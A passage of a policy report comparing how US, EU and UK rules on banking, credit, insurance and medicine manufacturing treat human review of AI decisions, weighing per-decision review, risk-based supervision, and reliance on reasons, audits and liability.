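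| Agent freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud | A customer cannot pay the rent | Yes, but the rent is late | Monitoring, and a person who reopens disputed accounts within hours |
| Agent refuses credit cards | An applicant loses credit for a false reason | Partly, if she applies again | Testing, a check of the stated reasons, and a person for unusual files |

If a system's risk tier depends on its degree of human oversight, a bank can move the system to a lower-risk tier by adding someone who clicks "approve". The EU's Article 22 has the same problem. An examiner would have to ask how many errors the reviewer catches before giving the bank any credit for the review.

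The OCC disclosed that it had used AI to help write the framework and that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", but it did not describe what that person checked.

### Better Markets' criticism

Better Markets, a nonprofit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, published its objections on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports three of them.

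The group's main objection is that the framework does not deal with the risk that a model rejects creditworthy people without a clear reason, so each bank decides for itself how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it cannot explain a refusal.

Morrison Foerster reports that, under the framework's compliance component, using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. The component also acknowledges that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain. The duty to give specific reasons therefore still applies, and the framework prompts examiners to ask about it. But the framework has no test for whether the reasons are true. Because the CFPB has withdrawn its circulars on complex models, lenders now have less official guidance on that question than they had in 2024.

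Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, objected that the framework omits a basic principle of bank supervision, that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk. This overstates the omission, because the governance component suggests that boards and senior managers "may" identify accountable executives and receive information on material uses. That is still weaker than a statement that they are ultimately responsible.

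Basil's remaining complaint, that the guidance is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, has some basis. Under the guidance, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category, and banks need not define a separate AI risk appetite (the amount of AI risk they will accept). Yet the governance component mentions that a board may set one. The statements are compatible because setting one is optional, but an examiner could reasonably wonder whether the OCC prefers that banks do so.

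How well this kind of supervision works also depends on examiners' time and powers. An agency that relies on supervising systems needs more examiner time as those systems multiply. In September the head of the OCC limited the number of days examiners can spend at a bank (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). The banking agencies have also raised the threshold for criticising banks. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked the agencies to drop these policies, saying they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

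### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. Its high-risk list includes software for choosing job applicants, judging most consumers' creditworthiness, and deciding on essential public benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

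The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 14 mostly governs how the system is designed. A lender could comply by buying software that lets staff see and reverse any refusal, even if staff look at only a few. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a list. Generally, nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though a law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

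Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the refusals that the lender's staff never looked at would still be solely automated.

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Companies and standards bodies had said they were not ready. Until December 2027, a European loan applicant's protection against a careless reviewer will therefore come from the GDPR and consumer credit law.

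### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would replace the wording about a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of the circumstances in which an organisation may make one. Those circumstances would still be contract, law and explicit consent.

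The change with the greatest practical effect is that, for contracts, it would no longer matter whether a person could have made the decision. A solely automated decision must now be "necessary" for the contract, and data protection authorities interpret that strictly. If a loan officer could reasonably assess the application, automation is hard to call necessary.

Suppose an online lender in France uses software to refuse loans and has no other exception to rely on. Today it has to argue that it cannot run its business with human assessors. Under the proposal, it would need to show only that it must assess creditworthiness to offer the contract, which is easy. It would then no longer need a person to review every refusal, only those that applicants contested. The safeguards in Article 22(3), including human intervention, would remain.

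The UK has gone further by removing the need for any exception in most cases. Both reforms move human review from before the decision to after a complaint.

The proposal needs the agreement of the Parliament and the member states, and until it becomes law the current article and the SCHUFA judgment apply. The Commission put the AI Act's new dates in a separate bill, which had to pass before the old date. The GDPR changes had no such deadline and are more contentious. They would also leave much of SCHUFA's difficulty in place, because a credit agency has no contract with the people it scores and could not easily use the wider exception.

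### Draft Annex 22: test the model or test the reviewer

In July 2025 the Commission published a draft Annex 22, on AI, to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines. Comments closed that October. Of these texts, the draft explains most clearly when human review may substitute for evidence about the software.

The draft covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these it allows only models that are both static, so they do not keep learning in use, and deterministic, so they always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models should not be used for critical purposes. If a firm uses them for less critical work, a qualified and trained person must make sure that each output is suitable for its purpose.

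A firm that replaces a manual process with a model has to show that the model performs at least as well, so it also has to measure how well its human inspectors perform. If inspectors catch 92 of every 100 cracked glass vials, a camera system that replaces them has to catch at least 92, on test images that its developers did not use to build it.

Under the draft, firms should also consider a model's confidence in each result. If it is very low, the system may have to report "undecided" and leave the vial to a person. Of 50,000 vials, perhaps 300 would go to an inspector. This is review by exception based on the model's own confidence, so it fails when the model is confidently wrong. Independent testing has to find those errors beforehand.

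The draft allows a firm to test the model less if a person makes the final decision, but it sets conditions. The firm must describe the operator's responsibility, train the operator, and monitor the operator's performance as it would any manual process. It must also keep records of the review. Depending on the risk and how little testing the firm did, someone may have to check every output. Human review therefore counts as a control only if the firm has evidence that the operator does it adequately.

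It is not entirely clear how the draft applies to Purolea's AI-written documents. A master production record directly affects the quality of a drug, which suggests that a language model should not write one. A firm could reply that drafting is not a critical use because the quality unit approves the text before anyone follows it, but the strength of that argument depends on how well the unit reviews the text.

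### Keep a person on every consequential decision

There are three positions in these texts. Where Article 22 still requires human involvement, data protection authorities come closest to wanting a person involved in every consequential decision. The UK regulator refuses to accept spot checks, and the Dutch authority doubts that matters of human insight should be left to an algorithm. California's law on refusing medical care reflects the same view.

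Their best argument is that the duty is owed to each person, however accurate the system is with everyone else. A wrong refusal may also cause harm that cannot be repaired, and a clinician who reads a patient's notes may find a fact the software never received.

Reading the file also makes refusals more expensive. If a clinician earns $120 an hour and spends ten minutes on a file, each refusal costs the insurer $20 in staff time, which it would save by approving. At the same wage, the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent would cost four cents. Twenty dollars will not deter an insurer from refusing a month of nursing care, but it may deter it from refusing a cheap blood test.

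The main difficulty is the evidence on whether reviewers catch errors. On balance, the doctors in the dermatology study made the AI's answers worse, and reviewers who face thousands of outputs work in far worse conditions. Their approvals may then legitimize a flawed system, as Ben Green argued.

Defenders of mandatory human review can answer that poor review is a reason to enforce the duty properly and apply it more narrowly. The Medicare Advantage rule applies it narrowly by requiring a clinician only for refusals. This argument holds while there are few enough refusals for reviewers to read. It is weaker once software is so accurate that reviewers introduce more errors than they remove, unless they have evidence the software lacks, such as a conversation with the patient's therapist.

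This position fits Medicare Advantage best, because wrongly refusing coverage can do lasting harm and the relevant facts are often in free-text notes, but it fits a mixing tank's temperature readings badly. It also describes what Article 22 now requires of EU firms that don't qualify for an exception.

### Supervise the system and review by risk

The OCC's version of the second position is that control should increase with the potential consequences of failure or misuse. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reached a similar view after its recruitment and lending experiment.

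Supporters of supervising systems can point to errors that no reviewer of single files will find. If an insurer's agent refuses every request for one type of wheelchair, each refusal may look reasonable, but a table of refusals by product would show the pattern. Supervision also directs limited attention to the outputs that could do the most harm. Under the OCC's framework, monitoring covers rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance.

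Critics can object that the firm supervises itself, since it chooses the tiers, thresholds and tests and profits from lenient ones. Many firms are also unprepared. The American Banker piece cites a Deloitte report in which close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, while 21 per cent had a mature way of governing them. Outside examiners could correct for this, but the OCC's examiners have a framework without enforceable standards and fewer days to apply it. Someone harmed by an error within the accepted rate may also never learn of the error.

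Supporters could draw a reply from Annex 22. A regulator can set the conditions itself, for example that a system must perform at least as well as the process it replaces and be tested on data its developers have not seen, and inspectors can ask for the results. Individuals can keep a right to challenge decisions, as they do under the UK's Article 22C. This answers the objection where products are uniform and inspectors can see the tests. It is less convincing for decisions about people. A lender, for example, rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so its error rate among refusals is partly unknown, however good its monitoring.

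Supervising systems instead of checking every output fits most naturally in drug manufacturing, where firms already validate processes, check equipment in proportion to its reliability and review exceptions. The quality unit would still have to approve procedures and batches. UK data protection law has also moved towards supervising systems for most decisions that do not use sensitive data.

### Drop the ritual and rely on reasons, audits and liability

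Few organisations argue for abolishing human review, but some reforms do not depend on it. In the week before its criticism of the OCC, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS. Neither reform requires a loan officer to look at the application. The American Banker piece focuses on accountability, including whether a bank could name the person answerable for each agent in its critical processes.

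On this view, a review that catches few errors is worse than admitting that software made the decision. Giving applicants reasons costs little, and audits can find faults in a model that an accurate statement of reasons would not reveal. Liability then lets the firm choose its own controls. A firm that pays for its mistakes will hire reviewers where they prevent more loss than they cost, and will stop paying reviewers who approve outputs without checking them.

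The weakness of private lawsuits is that they come after the harm and may award too little to change anyone's conduct. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant can recover actual losses and legal costs, but she may struggle to prove what a refusal cost her. Punitive damages are capped at $10,000 in an individual suit and, in a class action, at $500,000 or 1 per cent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A lender facing a class action over a million false notices would therefore risk at most 50 cents per notice in punitive damages.

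Liability also depends on the firm being able to pay. The American Banker piece reports that since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, and that software vendors commonly cap their own liability at 12 months of fees. A large bank can absorb an uninsured loss and has good reason to be careful. A company the size of Purolea might close, leaving injured customers with nothing.

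Supporters can reply that these are faults in the penalties, which legislators can raise, and that audits can take place before anyone sues. They can also limit their position to losses that money can compensate for, which usually include a refused card application. This would exclude a week without nursing care and a contaminated cream, so supporters would be conceding two of the four fields.

US credit law is the regime this approach fits, but only part of the approach is in place there. Lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and applicants can sue, but federal law does not require an independent audit of a lending model. The CFPB's April 2026 amendments also removed the effects test. If an auditor now found that a model refused far more women than men for no business reason, the finding would be useful to the lender but might not give it a federal legal reason to act.
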